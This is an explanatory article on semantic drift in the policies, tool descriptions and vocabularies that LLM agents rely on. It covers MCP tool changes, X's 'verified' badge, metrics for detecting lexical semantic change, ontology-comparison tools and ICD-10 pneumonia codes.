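# Detecting semantic drift in the sources that LLM agents act on

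## What is semantic drift, and how does it reach an agent's actions?

Semantic drift is a change over time in what a term or document means, or in what a software tool does, whether or not the wording changes. Linguists have long studied such changes in ordinary words. In computing, drift has become a more practical concern with LLM agents. These are programs in which a large language model (LLM), a system trained to predict and produce text, decides which steps to take toward a goal and carries them out by calling other software. An agent may edit code, book travel or answer customers, and it learns much of what it needs to know about the task by reading company policies, lists of defined terms, descriptions of its tools, and whatever those tools return. Each of these is a source, meaning something the agent relies on when choosing an action.

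Developers usually test an agent against its sources at one point in time. The agent may then work for months with sources that other people own and revise. Some go stale, meaning they were correct when written but no longer match what they describe. An agent that follows a stale source can take a wrong action without any error message.

### From source to action

An imaginary agent works on a sports news desk. An editor asks it to find out whether a runner has announced her retirement and, if so, to publish a short item. The task takes six steps, and a change in meaning can enter at any of them.

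1. The agent retrieves a document. It searches the desk's editorial guide and finds the rule that an announcement counts as confirmed if it comes from a verified account. The rule may be out of date, or a word in it may have changed meaning since an editor wrote it.
2. It reads the tool descriptions and schemas. A description tells the model in ordinary language what a tool does, and a schema is the formal list of arguments that the tool accepts. Suppose that there are tools for searching posts, looking up an account and publishing an item. If a programmer has revised the code of one and left its description alone, the model reads an account of a tool that no longer exists.
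3. It chooses a tool. The model picks the account lookup because that description fits the task better than its neighbors do. A new neighbor with a similar description can tip the choice the other way, even though the lookup works as before.
4. It fills in the arguments, here the runner's username and the details wanted. An argument can keep its name and change its effect: a limit of 24 that used to count hours may now count posts.
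5. It reads the result, which includes the line `verified: true`. How much this tells the agent depends on the platform's rule for setting the value, and the platform can change that rule.
6. It acts, by calling the publishing tool. If that tool used to save a draft for an editor and now sends the item straight to readers, the same call has a different consequence.

Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, set out a single tool call in a form that makes this dependence easy to see. With one letter changed, the model receives a text

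c = [S ‖ M ‖ T ‖ q],

which joins the developer's standing instructions S, stored memories about the user M, the tool's definition T and the user's request q. The model then draws the values θ of the tool's parameters from a probability distribution f(θ | c). Retrieved documents and the results of earlier calls join the same text. What the tool really does appears nowhere in c, except as far as its definition and its past results reveal it.

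### How sources reach the agent

Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that LLM applications use to discover and call outside tools. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes it as a way to connect AI assistants to the systems that hold data. Its use has grown quickly, and in the July release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026), its maintainers counted close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software libraries.

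A program called a server offers the tools, and the agent's side, the client, requests a list of them and calls the ones that the model selects. The Model Context Protocol specification requires every tool to have a name and an input schema, but a description and an output schema are optional. The Model Context Protocol (2026) documentation includes a sample tool named `get_weather`, which has the description "Get current weather information for a location" and an argument `location` that takes a city name or zip code.

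The specification allows a server's set of tools to change over time. It recommends, but does not require, that servers supporting change notices send them to subscribed clients. Since July 2026, clients can also cache the tool list for a period the server suggests, so an agent may act on a list the server has already replaced. The notices cover only changes to the list. If the owner of `get_weather` switches its readings from Celsius to Fahrenheit without changing the tool's definition, the list stays the same and the protocol calls for no notice.

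A registry is a public catalog that lists Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers under fixed names. The MCP project runs an official one, which is still in preview. Its versioning rules require a new version string for each publication and forbid later edits to what the publisher entered under that version. The sample entry in Anthropic's *MCP Subregistry Server* contains a name, a description, a version, packages for local installation and the web addresses of remote servers. Even when the entry stays the same, the owner of a remote server can change the code that runs at its address.

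Documents usually reach an agent by retrieval. A search system splits a collection into passages, scores each for similarity to the agent's query, and puts the best matches into the text the model reads. Because similarity measures topic, a three-year-old passage about refunds may score as high as the current one, or higher if its phrasing is closer to the query.

Skill files are reusable written procedures that an agent loads and follows, such as how to prepare a monthly report or release a new version of a program. They tend to name specific commands, file locations and tools. A skill file can therefore become outdated when things its writer does not control change, even if the file itself stays the same.

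### Wording and meaning

We can classify the changes an agent may encounter by whether the wording it reads has changed and whether the meaning has changed. For a tool, "wording" here includes everything the model reads about it, including the list of neighboring tools, and "meaning" is what the tool does.

| | Same meaning | New meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same wording | No change | Silent change: `get_weather` returns Fahrenheit under its old description |
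| New wording | Harmless rewriting of a document; interface drift in a tool, such as renaming `location` to `place` | Open redefinition: the description now states that readings are in Fahrenheit |

Semantic drift covers the right-hand column. Interface drift is a change in a tool's wording, parameter names or neighbors while its function stays the same. It can still do damage, since a saved call that uses the old parameter name may fail, and a reworded description may lead the model to pick another tool. But the failed call produces an error, and comparing the old text with the new will find the edit. That comparison also flags every harmless rewording, because it doesn't by itself separate the changes that matter from those that don't.

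An open redefinition gives the agent the information it needs, provided the agent reads the new text and not a saved copy of the old. The boundary between open redefinition and silent change is not perfectly sharp. A silent change raises no error and keeps the existing names, so a new description under an old name is silent for a program that checks only names, but open for a model that reads the description.

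Semantic drift is hardest to see when the wording stays the same but its meaning changes. Let w stand for the facts that give the text its meaning, such as the code behind a tool. The outcome of a call depends on both θ and w. A silent change replaces w with some w′ but leaves c, and therefore f(θ | c), the same. The agent makes the same calls with the same probabilities, and only their effects differ. A check based only on c must give the same answer before and after the change, or the same answers equally often if it involves chance, however capable the model that performs it. Detecting the change requires evidence from outside c, such as an earlier record of the tool's behavior, a notice on another page, or a test call.

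A hint of the change may also come from the next result. In Chicago in July, a reading of 85 would reveal the switch to Fahrenheit. A reading of 10 in January would look like a mild day in Celsius, although the actual temperature is about −12 °C. Only some results therefore make the change clear, and whether agents notice the hints needs to be tested experimentally.

### The case of Twitter's "verified" mark

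For years Twitter (now X) placed a blue checkmark beside the names of "verified" accounts. X's *Legacy Verification policy* still lists the old criteria. An account had to be authentic, notable and active, and its holder had to confirm their identity with a government-issued document, an official website that referred to the account, or an email address at an official domain. Parody accounts, fan accounts and accounts that promoted the sale of the badge could not have one.

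The company began to sell the badge to subscribers in late 2022 and started to wind down the old program on April 1, 2023. X's help page now says the checkmark means that the account has an active subscription to X Premium, its paid service, and meets some eligibility requirements, not that it has passed ID verification. The requirements include a display name and photo, recent activity, a confirmed phone number and no signs of deception. In guidance from 2024, X said it would not review subscribers against the active, notable and authentic criteria. Accounts that had earned the mark under those criteria lost it unless they subscribed. The badge looked the same throughout, and *Renting credibility* (Samyn and Rossetti, 2026), a commentary for the European consumer organization BEUC, identifies this as the source of users' confusion.

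Before the change, an impostor who copied the runner's name and photo would have had to get past an identity check to get the badge. The sports desk's agent finds no badge on the false announcement and publishes nothing. After the change, an impostor who pays and gets past X's review for deception has the same badge as anyone else, and the agent reports a retirement that never happened. The agent can now also miss the runner's real announcement, because her account has no badge if she does not subscribe. The rule in the editorial guide has the same wording in both periods, and the agent applies it correctly in both.

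An agent would more likely get this information through X's application programming interface (API), which programs use to request data, and where the documentation is less clear. As of May 2026, the entry for the `verified` field in X's *Data Dictionary* still reflected the abandoned policy, stating that a verified account "lets people know that an account of public interest is authentic". X's *User object*, an older reference page, had the same explanation in September 2025. Neither page specifies whether the field is true for a paying subscriber. If it is, the field's meaning has changed without an update to its description. If it is not, the field no longer matches the visible badge, and the agent's decision depends on which one it checks.

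X did provide ways to tell the cases apart. Its *Changelog* for December 21, 2022 lists a new field, `verified_type`, with the values blue, business, government or none, and the Data Dictionary also lists `is_identity_verified`. But a program receives these fields only if it requests them. An agent built earlier still requests `verified` and still gets a valid true or false. Its developer would not have learned of the problem from the changelog, whose entries for 2022 and 2023 list no change in what `verified` means. Another field gives the subscription type, but it returns "None" for every account except the one making the request, so the agent cannot use it to check whether a stranger has paid.

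The badge's label has since changed while its meaning stayed the same, the reverse of the earlier change. Bellissens (2026), in *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, reported that the Commission issued the fine on December 5, 2025, under the European Union's law on online platforms, partly because it found the checkmark misleading. X then stopped calling badge holders "verified" in the European Economic Area and began calling them "Premium". An agent that searches European pages for "verified" could now miss badge holders whose status has not changed. X disputes the decision, and Cook and Chan (2026), in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*, reported in September that the US Justice Department had applied to support X's case at the EU's General Court.

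One badge can thus fall in several cells of the table. The same change was an open redefinition for a person who read X's help page in 2023 and a silent change for an agent that checked only for the badge. We therefore need to know which text the agent reads before we can classify a change as silent.

### Concept drift and other uses of the word

Concept drift is an older and narrower term from machine learning. It means that the relation between a model's input x and the outcome y it predicts has changed, so for some x, the probability P(y | x) is different at a later time. For example, a model that forecasts a shop's sales from its advertising will lose accuracy if customers begin to respond to advertisements differently.

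The checkmark can serve as such a predictor. Let x = 1 if an account has the checkmark and y = 1 if it belongs to the person it names. Suppose ten accounts use the runner's name and one is hers. If the old identity check worked perfectly, only her account could have the checkmark, so P(y = 1 | x = 1) was 1. This probability falls to 1/2 if she and one impostor both subscribe, and to 0 if only the impostor does, so semantic drift has caused concept drift.

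The two can also occur separately. Just after a platform adopts a new badge rule, before any account gains or loses a badge, the badge's meaning has changed but P(y | x) has not. In the shop example, the probabilities shift although no term, document or tool has changed its meaning.

The difference affects both detection and repair. One standard approach to concept drift tracks a model's error rate and raises an alarm when the rate crosses a threshold, which requires a steady supply of correct answers to compare with the predictions. The sports desk's agent may look up the runner only once, and it may not get a correct answer until she complains. But semantic drift often leaves traces that a checker can examine before the agent acts, such as a revised policy page or a tool that answers a test call differently. Engineers commonly retrain a predictor after concept drift, whereas someone has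 to write a new sentence for a stale editorial guide.

"Drift" also refers to several faults that can occur even when no source changes meaning. An agent's behavior drifts when it starts responding differently to the same sources, for example after its vendor updates the underlying model. Dabas and colleagues study memory-induced tool-drift, in which personal preferences stored in the agent's memory influence tool arguments to which they are irrelevant. For example, the agent chooses a quick data check over a thorough one because the user skims novels. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) defines intent drift as the failure in which instructions that the user has already replaced or withdrawn still influence the agent's answer or action.

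## How can a change in a word's meaning be detected from text?

Although a change in a word's meaning is sometimes announced, as when X explained its new badge on a help page, researchers usually have to infer it from how people use the word. Linguists call such changes lexical semantic change. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual approach, which is to compare the contexts in which a word appears in two periods and take a difference as evidence that its meaning has changed. This works best with many uses of each word, far more than a typical manual or tool description contains.

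### The main kinds of change

A word's meaning can broaden to cover more things or narrow to cover fewer. *Moon* broadened: it once referred mainly to the Earth's satellite and now also covers the satellites of other planets. *Byte* narrowed: in early computing a byte could have six, eight or some other number of bits, but today it almost always has eight.

In a shift of sense, a word comes to mean something else, often something that resembles the old meaning or is closely associated with it. *Computer* used to mean a person who did calculations and now means a machine. *Board*, in an example from Phan-Tat and colleagues, went from meaning a table to meaning the people sitting around it, and then a governing body. The old sense may survive beside the new one, as with *mouse*, which can mean the animal or the pointing device, or it may all but disappear, as with *computer*.

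When a word's meaning broadens, a rule written for the old sense applies to cases its writer never considered. When the meaning narrows, the rule leaves out cases the writer meant to include. When the meaning shifts, the rule may apply to the wrong things altogether, as the sports desk's rule did once "verified" no longer implied an identity check.

### From uses to vectors

The standard method has three steps.

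1. Collect every sentence that contains the word from an earlier and a later body of text.
2. Turn each use into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. A language model called an encoder computes the vector from the word and its surroundings, so uses in similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions.
3. Measure how far the later set of vectors lies from the earlier set.

The distance between two single uses a and b is usually the cosine distance, δ(a, b) = 1 − cos(a, b). It is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Let A be the n vectors from the earlier period and B the m vectors from the later one. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, give the two most common ways to compare the sets. Prototype distance (PRT) compares the average vectors:

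PRT(A, B) = δ(μ_A, μ_B), where μ_A = (1/n) Σ a and μ_B = (1/m) Σ b.

Average pairwise distance (APD) compares every earlier use with every later one and averages the results:

APD(A, B) = (1/nm) Σ_a Σ_b δ(a, b).

Older systems computed a single vector for each word in each period. Vectors learned separately for two periods have different axes, so the two spaces must be aligned before they can be compared. Wittek, Darányi and colleagues (2015) avoided this step by using random indexing in *Monitoring Term Drift Based on Semantic Consistency in an Evolving Vector Field*. They gave each document a random vector with only a few nonzero entries and built a word's vector by adding up the vectors of the contexts in which it occurred. Because they kept the same random seed for every period, they could compare the resulting spaces directly.

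The study applied the method to 12.8 million Amazon book reviews, split into three periods, and arranged the words on a two-dimensional map. It then used WordNet, a database of relations between English words, to check whether words that landed on the same point were related in meaning. Among points with at least three words, the share that passed this check fell from 28.7% to 26.9% and then 25.9%, a decline that was not statistically significant. The test covered the vocabulary as a whole, so it could not have identified which words had changed.

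### A worked example

Suppose that a company's old manuals use *token* only for a login credential, and its new manuals also use it for the small pieces of text that a language model processes. We collect ten uses of the word from each period. All ten old uses mean the credential, while eight of the new uses mean the credential and two mean a piece of text. The word *port* has not changed. In both periods, five uses mean a physical socket and five mean a numbered network address. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume an encoder that gives every use the vector (1, 0) for the word's first sense and (0, 1) for its second.

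For *token*, the average vectors are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.2). Their cosine is 0.8/√0.68 ≈ 0.97, so PRT is about 0.03. Of the 100 pairs of an old and a new use, 20 join different senses and have a distance of 1, so APD is 0.20. For *port*, both averages are (0.5, 0.5), so PRT is 0. APD is 0.50, though, because half of the 100 pairs join different senses.

| Word | What happened | PRT | APD | Nearest-match distance |
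|---|---|---|---|---|
| *token* | Gained a second sense | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| *port* | Nothing | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

The two measures rank the words in opposite orders. PRT correctly puts *token* first, but by a margin so small that noise in real vectors could hide it. APD puts the unchanged word, *port*, first because it counts the ordinary variety of a word's senses as distance. We can correct for this by subtracting the average distance between uses within the same period. If each use is also paired with itself, the within-period averages for *token* are 0 and 0.32. Their mean is 0.16, which leaves 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04. For *port*, both averages are 0.50, which leaves 0.50 − 0.50 = 0.

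The last column follows a measure that Goworek and Dubossarsky introduced. For each use, it takes the distance to the closest use in the other period, then averages these distances in each direction. Every old use of *token* has a perfect match among the new ones, but two of the ten new uses have no match among the old, so the directional scores are 0 and 0.20, and their mean is 0.10. New uses without old counterparts suggest that a word's meaning has broadened, while the reverse suggests narrowing. *Quantifying Lexical Semantic Shift via Unbalanced Optimal Transport* (2024) also matches uses across periods and gives each use a score, so a reader can find the sentences behind a result.

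Nearest matching misses changes in how often each of a word's senses is used. If a word keeps the same two senses but their proportions change from 9:1 to 1:9, every use still has a perfect match and the distance stays at 0. Goworek and Dubossarsky therefore also tested a one-to-one version, which can match each use only once and would give a distance of 0.80 in this example.

### Counting senses and asking a language model

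A distance of 0.20 does not tell a reader what changed. An alternative is to group the uses into senses and compare how often each sense occurs. Schlechtweg, McGillivray and colleagues (2020), in *SemEval-2020 Task 1*, illustrate this with *cell*. In their example, the earlier text has 12 uses that mean a chamber, 18 from biology and none that mean a phone. The later text has 4, 11 and 18. The word has gained a sense, and we can also calculate how much the proportions have changed. If P and Q are the two lists of proportions and M is their average, the Jensen–Shannon distance is

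G = √(½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)).

It runs from 0 for identical proportions to 1 for no overlap, and for *cell* it comes to about 0.60.

Comparing how often each sense of a word is used depends on having the right list of senses, and it misses changes within a sense. In *Threshold-Calibrated Word Sense Disambiguation*, Baes and Haslam (2026) examined 109,940 uses of *schizophrenia* in US news from 1985 to 2025. They found that the word had broadened without a shift in how often each sense was used.

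Language models can supply the list of a word's senses. Goworek and Dubossarsky had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a set of dictionary definitions for each word, then replaced the vector of each use with its distances from those definitions, so that each number corresponds to a definition a person can read. With encoders trained on a single language, the nearest-match measure worked best on these distances.

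A language model can also be asked directly whether a term's meaning has changed. In *Beyond frequency measures*, Liu, Gerdes and Deltorn (2026) had experts sort technical terms from astrophysics and language processing into three classes: outside the field, stable, and changed in meaning. GPT-4.1-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B did the same task and agreed with the experts on 52% to 67% of terms. On a subset of the language-processing terms, a second expert agreed with the original labels only 58% of the time, so some of the disagreement must arise because many terms have no clear answer. All three models are well behind the best now available, so these figures are a weak guide to what a current model could do.

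### SemEval-2020 Task 1 and later results

Researchers had no common test for these methods until Schlechtweg and colleagues organized SemEval-2020 Task 1. They chose 31 to 48 words in each of English, German, Latin and Swedish. The English texts came from 1810–1860 and 1960–2010. The organizers used historical dictionaries to find words whose meanings had probably changed, and paired each with a stable word of the same part of speech and similar frequency over time.

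For the three modern languages, annotators read up to 100 uses of each word per period and rated pairs of uses on a scale from 1 (unrelated meanings) to 4 (identical). A program then clustered the uses into senses. For Latin, which has no native speakers, annotators compared up to 30 uses per period with dictionary definitions. The work took about 100,000 judgments and 1,000 hours.

Competitors had to decide whether each word had gained or lost a sense, and to rank all the words by how much they had changed. A word could count as unchanged on the yes-or-no question and still score high for degree of change. The German *Eintagsfliege* (mayfly) had the same two main senses in both periods, but their proportions differed enough to give it a change score of 0.66. Thirty-three teams submitted 186 systems. The best average accuracy on the yes-or-no question was 0.687, against 0.576 for always answering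 "no change". The best average rank correlation was 0.527, where 1 would be a perfect ranking and 0 no relation. The leading systems used one vector for each word in each period rather than one for each use, which surprised the organizers.

Encoders with more specific training have since scored higher. XL-LEXEME is a multilingual encoder trained on examples to detect whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. No system in the 2020 ranking exceeded a correlation of .436 on the English words. *Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features* (2026) lists correlations on the same words of .757 for XL-LEXEME and .774 for a method called SDML. Across datasets in seven languages, Goworek and Dubossarsky obtained .694 by combining XL-LEXEME with one-to-one matching and compressed vectors, compared with .635 for APD and .643 for PRT on the full vectors.

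These are large gains over 2020, but the test is too small to separate the top scorers. Phan-Tat and colleagues calculate that a correlation of .50 on 37 English words is compatible with a true value from about .21 to .71. The same formula gives .774 a range of roughly .60 to .88, and .757 is well within it. They also found that scanning errors fill parts of the Swedish and German texts, and that the verb *land* is labeled as a noun in some English sentences. The official answers list the German *Seminar* as unchanged, although they found strong evidence that its meaning had moved from a university department to the courses taught there.

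### Frequency and topic

A harder test is to search a whole vocabulary for changes that nobody has picked out in advance. Umarova, Lee and Kim (2025) did this in *Current Semantic-change Quantification Methods Struggle with Discovery in the Wild*, using posts from 2011–2013 and 2017 on a forum for Liverpool Football Club supporters. They took the 15 words that each method ranked highest and had people read samples of how each word was used. For most methods, fewer than half of these words had changed in meaning. On the English SemEval texts, where the organizers had chosen words likely to have changed and balanced them with stable ones, more than half had.

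Rare words cause many of the false alarms. Umarova and colleagues give the example of a word with two equally common senses that occurs once in each period. There is a 50% chance that the two uses have different senses, even though the word's meaning hasn't changed. With 1,000 uses in each period, the chance of seeing only one sense in the first and only the other in the second is negligible. Very common words such as prepositions also get high scores because they occur in varied contexts. In 2020, some systems' scores correlated above .8 with measures of word frequency, even though the organizers had matched the words to prevent this.

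A change of topic can be mistaken for a change of meaning. After the footballer Fernando Torres left Liverpool in 2011, supporters wrote about him differently, so the contexts of "Torres" changed a lot even though the name still referred to the same man. Umarova and colleagues removed proper names for this reason, but the same thing can happen with ordinary words. If a company's security team writes most of its manuals one year and its sales team the next, the contexts of *account* will shift even if both teams mean the same thing by it.

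The basic measures did especially poorly on technical terms in a study by Liu and colleagues, which compared astrophysics abstracts from 2010 and 2024. Experts labeled 133 of 498 terms as changed, so random picks would be right about 27% of the time. Of the 50 terms with the greatest distance between average vectors, 28% had changed, and of the top 50 by APD, 20% had. Ranking terms by growth in popularity gave 62%. A more elaborate distance measure, which scales the gap between the averages by the spread of the uses, reached 60%. But its scores for the changed terms correlated at .65 with growth in popularity, so part of its success may come from frequency. The comparison also favors frequency somewhat, because the researchers drew 200 of their 500 candidates from the terms with the most significant rises in use.

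A raw distance therefore means little without a control. One common control is a permutation test, which shuffles the period labels of the uses many times and counts how often the shuffled distance is as large as the real one. Liu and colleagues ran 1,000 shuffles per term. Ranking the terms by this test raised the correlation with the experts' labels in astrophysics from .13 to .17, but it cut the share of correct terms in the top 20 from 75% to 35%. The drop may be partly because the test rules out only chance. A change of topic also makes the contexts differ between periods, so a word can pass the test without changing its meaning. A better check on topic is to compare the word with stable words from the same texts that have similar frequency and subject matter. If *account*, *user* and *password* have all moved by the same amount, new authors or new subjects are a likelier cause than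 three simultaneous changes of meaning.

### Separating vocabulary, structure and meaning

Two texts can differ even if no word has changed its meaning. *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* (Chang, Halder and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of difference between a new text x and a reference collection D, which in the paper's experiments is a model's training data.

- Vocabulary drift is a difference in the choice of words. Their measure is −(1/k) Σ log P(w), where w runs over the k content words of x and P(w) is the frequency of w among the content words of D. It is high when x uses words that are rare in D.
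- Structural drift is a difference in grammar. The measure is similar, but it replaces each word with its part of speech and predicts that from the four before it.
- Semantic drift is a difference in meaning. For each content word of x, they take the average pairwise distance between its vectors in x and in D, and then average over the words.

"The dog was happy" and "The beagle was ecstatic" are close in meaning but have high vocabulary drift. "That salamander is sick!" can mean that the salamander is impressive or that it is ill, with the same vocabulary and structure. In practice, the measures of vocabulary, structural and semantic drift overlap, with correlations between .10 and .50 depending on the task.

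Chang and colleagues used these measures to predict how accurately language models would classify reviews and pairs of sentences from unfamiliar domains. Their predictions of overall accuracy had an average error 16.8% lower than predictions from earlier measures. Predictions for single texts, which an agent would need when deciding whether to trust one document, were much weaker. For one model trained on telephone conversations and tested on fiction, the measures ranked examples by likely correctness with a score of .532, where .5 is chance.

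The distinction is still useful for sorting edits. If a tool description shows high vocabulary drift but little semantic drift, probably only its wording has changed, which makes it a candidate for interface drift. But none of the three measures can detect a silent change, because they depend on the text alone.

### Words in communities of AI agents

AI agents now also write much of the text in which words might change meaning. Lin, Chang and colleagues studied MoltBook, a forum with more than 170,000 registered AI agents, in *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026). They compared its first eight weeks with eight-week windows from eight Reddit forums and with 19 years of posts on PTT, a Taiwanese discussion board. For each week (or month, on PTT), they computed a vector for every word, starting from a shared model so that the vectors were comparable.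 They then measured the average cosine distance between words' vectors in consecutive periods.

The average was .226 on MoltBook, .120 on Reddit and .111 on PTT. One of the tracked words, *crustafarian*, refers to followers of a religion that agents on MoltBook had founded. Its closest neighbors at first included *crustafarianism* and *tenets*, and later *scripture* and *taoism*.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether a large change in a word one week tended to be followed by another the next week. The correlation was .313 on Reddit and .167 on MoltBook, where it did not differ significantly from the correlation when the weeks were shuffled (p = .41). They suggest that human communities build on earlier conventions, while the agents' underlying models do not learn from the forum.

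The evidence for this is thin. Eight weeks give only seven week-to-week steps, and the word histories illustrating the finding come from groups of three to six words. When Lin and colleagues drew eight-week samples from a longer Reddit series, the average correlation fell to .021, below MoltBook's figure, so eight weeks of data are too few to establish which community has the stronger pattern.

The twofold difference in drift is also less reliable than it looks. With the time labels shuffled, MoltBook still had a drift of .101, compared with .017 for PTT, which means much of its score does not depend on the order of events. A check of the 500 words that drifted most on each platform, using XL-LEXEME, put MoltBook only about 15% above Reddit. Chirper, a second platform for AI agents, had a drift of .135, not far above the human forums.

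MoltBook was a new forum, so growth may also have inflated its drift score. As a control, Lin and colleagues analyzed the first eight weeks of a new human forum, r/vibecoding, and measured a drift of .461, about twice MoltBook's. They attribute this to the forum's rapid growth, from 25 documents in the first week to 644 in the sixth, and do not treat the two scores as comparable.

### Short sources

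A manual or tool description rarely uses a word often enough for these methods to work. In the sample description "Get current weather information for a location", each word occurs once. The *Survey of Computational Approaches to Lexical Semantic Change* (2018) noted that few methods could handle words with few occurrences. Umarova and colleagues left words out of their searches if they had fewer than 12 uses in the Liverpool posts or fewer than 20 in the SemEval texts.

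When a word has only one use in each period, PRT and APD both reduce to δ(a, b), the distance between those two uses. This distance is 0 if the sentence is unchanged, even if the tool it describes now behaves differently. If someone has rephrased the sentence, the distance will usually be above 0, whether or not the meaning changed.

A permutation test cannot help with so few uses either. With three uses in each period, there are 20 ways to assign the period labels. Swapping the two periods gives the same distance, so even the most extreme result has a p-value of 2/20, or .10. With four uses in each period, the minimum is 2/70, or about .03. That is below the usual threshold of .05 for a single word, but not after correcting for tests of dozens of words.

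A checker can look for more uses of the word in sources such as release notes, support forums and bug reports about the same tool. These give the method more data, but the result reflects how users write about a feature, which may lag behind what the owner now means by it. If the owner publishes a definition, a language model or a person can compare the old and new versions, and formal vocabularies make such comparisons more exact. When nobody has written about a change in a tool's behavior, a checker has to make a test call to detect it.

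## How can a change be detected in a formal vocabulary or a term that agents share?

Formal vocabularies are easier to compare than ordinary text because their owners publish the definitions in versions. A controlled vocabulary is an agreed list of terms for recording information, such as the codes that hospitals use for diagnoses. An ontology also describes how the things on the list relate to each other, in a form that software can process, for example that pneumococcal pneumonia is a kind of pneumonia and that a certain bacterium causes it. An agent may have to consult one of these before it calls a tool, for instance to find a diagnosis code or a machine's identifier.

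Each entry in a formal vocabulary stands for a concept, but people may use several terms for one concept or one term for several. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (Patterson, South and colleagues, 2026) gives "LVEF" and "ejection fraction" as two terms for the same heart measurement, and "PE" as a term that can mean pulmonary edema, pulmonary embolism or physical examination. A vocabulary avoids this confusion by giving each concept its own identifier, but the identifier can stay the same while its meaning changes.

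### Label, intension and extension

*Concept drift and how to identify it* (Wang, Schlobach and Klein, 2011) divides the meaning of a concept into its label (the name people use for it), its intension (the properties that define it) and its extension (everything that falls under it). The paper calls a change in any of these "concept drift", a term that has a different meaning in machine learning.

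Their main example is the European Union (EU), which started with six countries in the 1950s. Its label changed from European Community to European Union. Its intension changed as the union, originally based on economic treaties, took on political and military roles, and the extension of "EU country" changed each time a state joined. But X's "verified" badge kept its label for years after its intension and extension had changed.

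A program can compare the labels and written definitions in two versions of a vocabulary. Comparing a concept's extension, the set of things that fall under it, is harder because a vocabulary often doesn't list those things.

### Scoring two versions

Stavropoulos, Andreadis and colleagues (2016), in *SemaDrift*, turned this account into software for Protégé, a popular program for editing ontologies. SemaDrift gives each part of a concept a score from 0 (no similarity) to 1 (full similarity). For labels it compares the strings of letters. For intensions and extensions it uses the Jaccard similarity,

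J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

which is the number of items that two sets have in common, divided by the number in either. The "whole" score is the average of the three.

The EU had 27 members in 2010 and 27 in 2021, but Croatia had joined and the United Kingdom had left. The two lists share 26 countries and contain 28 between them, so their Jaccard similarity, J, is 26/28, or about 0.93. Comparing only the totals would have shown no change.

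Stavropoulos and colleagues tried the tool on ontologies they built from a log of software-based artworks acquired by the Tate galleries. Between the 2011 and 2012 versions, three categories kept their labels and properties, but artworks moved among them. Works listed as computer-based in 2011 appeared under mixed-media and software-based art in 2012, and Tate stopped using the term "computer-based" after that year. An agent searching for software-based art would have received a different set of works each year under the same label.

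SemaDrift compares every old concept with every new one, without assuming that concepts with the same name are the same. This helps when an owner has renamed a concept, but it makes the overall average misleading. The three Tate categories shared half their properties, so each scored 1 against its own later version and 0.5 against the other two. The average over all nine pairs was (3 × 1 + 6 × 0.5)/9, or 0.667, although no property had changed. Only the scores for matching concepts are evidence of stability here.

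*OntoDrift* (Capobianco, Cavaliere and Senatore, 2020) instead matches concepts by their formal identifiers. It also compares the broader, narrower and equivalent concepts around each one in the hierarchy. In the 2004 and 2006 Tate ontologies, "Equipment" had the same label, properties and instances, so SemaDrift gave it a perfect score of 1. But only a third of its broader concepts and 22% of its narrower ones were common to both versions, and OntoDrift gave it 0.43.

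OntoDrift scores a whole vocabulary by multiplying the average similarity of the concepts found in both versions by the share of all concepts found in both, so additions and removals also lower the score. For two versions of DBpedia, a large knowledge base, counting them lowered the score from 0.66 to 0.22.

The two tools can score the same pair of versions very differently. For the Tate ontologies of 2011 and 2012, OntoDrift gives 1.00 and SemaDrift gives 0.24. SemaDrift averages over unrelated concepts, which can explain its low score. OntoDrift's perfect score is harder to explain because artworks moved between categories, and Capobianco and colleagues do not address it. Neither team tested its scores against changes that experts had identified beforehand, so nobody knows what score should prompt a warning. The scores are more useful for showing a reviewer which part of which concept to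 check.

### A diagnosis code that kept its label

American hospitals record diagnoses with a code set called ICD-10-CM, in which J12.89 stands for "Other viral pneumonia". When COVID-19 appeared, the set had no code for the pneumonia it causes. From April 2020, coders could record the disease as U07.1, and they added J12.89 for the pneumonia. *New codes for COVID-19* (Selman-Holman) explains that a new code, J12.82, replaced J12.89 for COVID-19 pneumonia on January 1, 2021. The label of J12.89 stayed the same throughout, but the diagnoses it covered grew to include COVID-19 pneumonia and then shrank again.

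A hospital might have 100 pneumonia cases that belong under J12.89 by the 2020 rules, 80 of them due to COVID-19. Only 20 of the 100 belong there by the January rules, so the similarity of the extensions is 20/100, or 0.20. The label scores 1. If the recorded properties also score 1, SemaDrift's whole score is (1 + 1 + 0.20)/3, or 0.73. The code therefore looks fairly stable even though it has lost four-fifths of its cases.

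The comparison works only if someone classifies the same cases under both sets of rules. The December and January patients are different people, so comparing their records directly would give an extension score of 0 even if the rules had stayed the same.

An agent that tracks J12.89 from month to month would report a sharp fall in "other viral pneumonia" in January, even if patients were falling ill at the same rate. An agent with a saved search for records with both U07.1 and J12.89 would conclude that COVID-19 pneumonia had almost vanished. Both codes are still valid, so neither search produces an error.

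The same thing happened to Z20.828. AuntMinnie's *New diagnosis codes related to COVID-19 take effect in 2021* gives its label as "Contact with and (suspected) exposure to other viral communicable diseases". Coders had used it for exposure to COVID-19 until that exposure received its own code, Z20.822.

In *Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century*, Cimino (1998) argued that vocabularies should have no "not elsewhere classified" terms. Such a term is defined only as whatever the other entries leave out, so its meaning can change whenever the owner adds an entry. Cimino called this "semantic drift" and noted that it makes old records hard to interpret.

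### What version identifiers and deprecation rules record

A version identifier shows which edition of a vocabulary was in force when someone recorded a code, so a hospital can interpret a 2020 record by the 2020 rules. The vocabulary's owners can also deprecate an entry, which means keeping it with a warning not to use it for new records.

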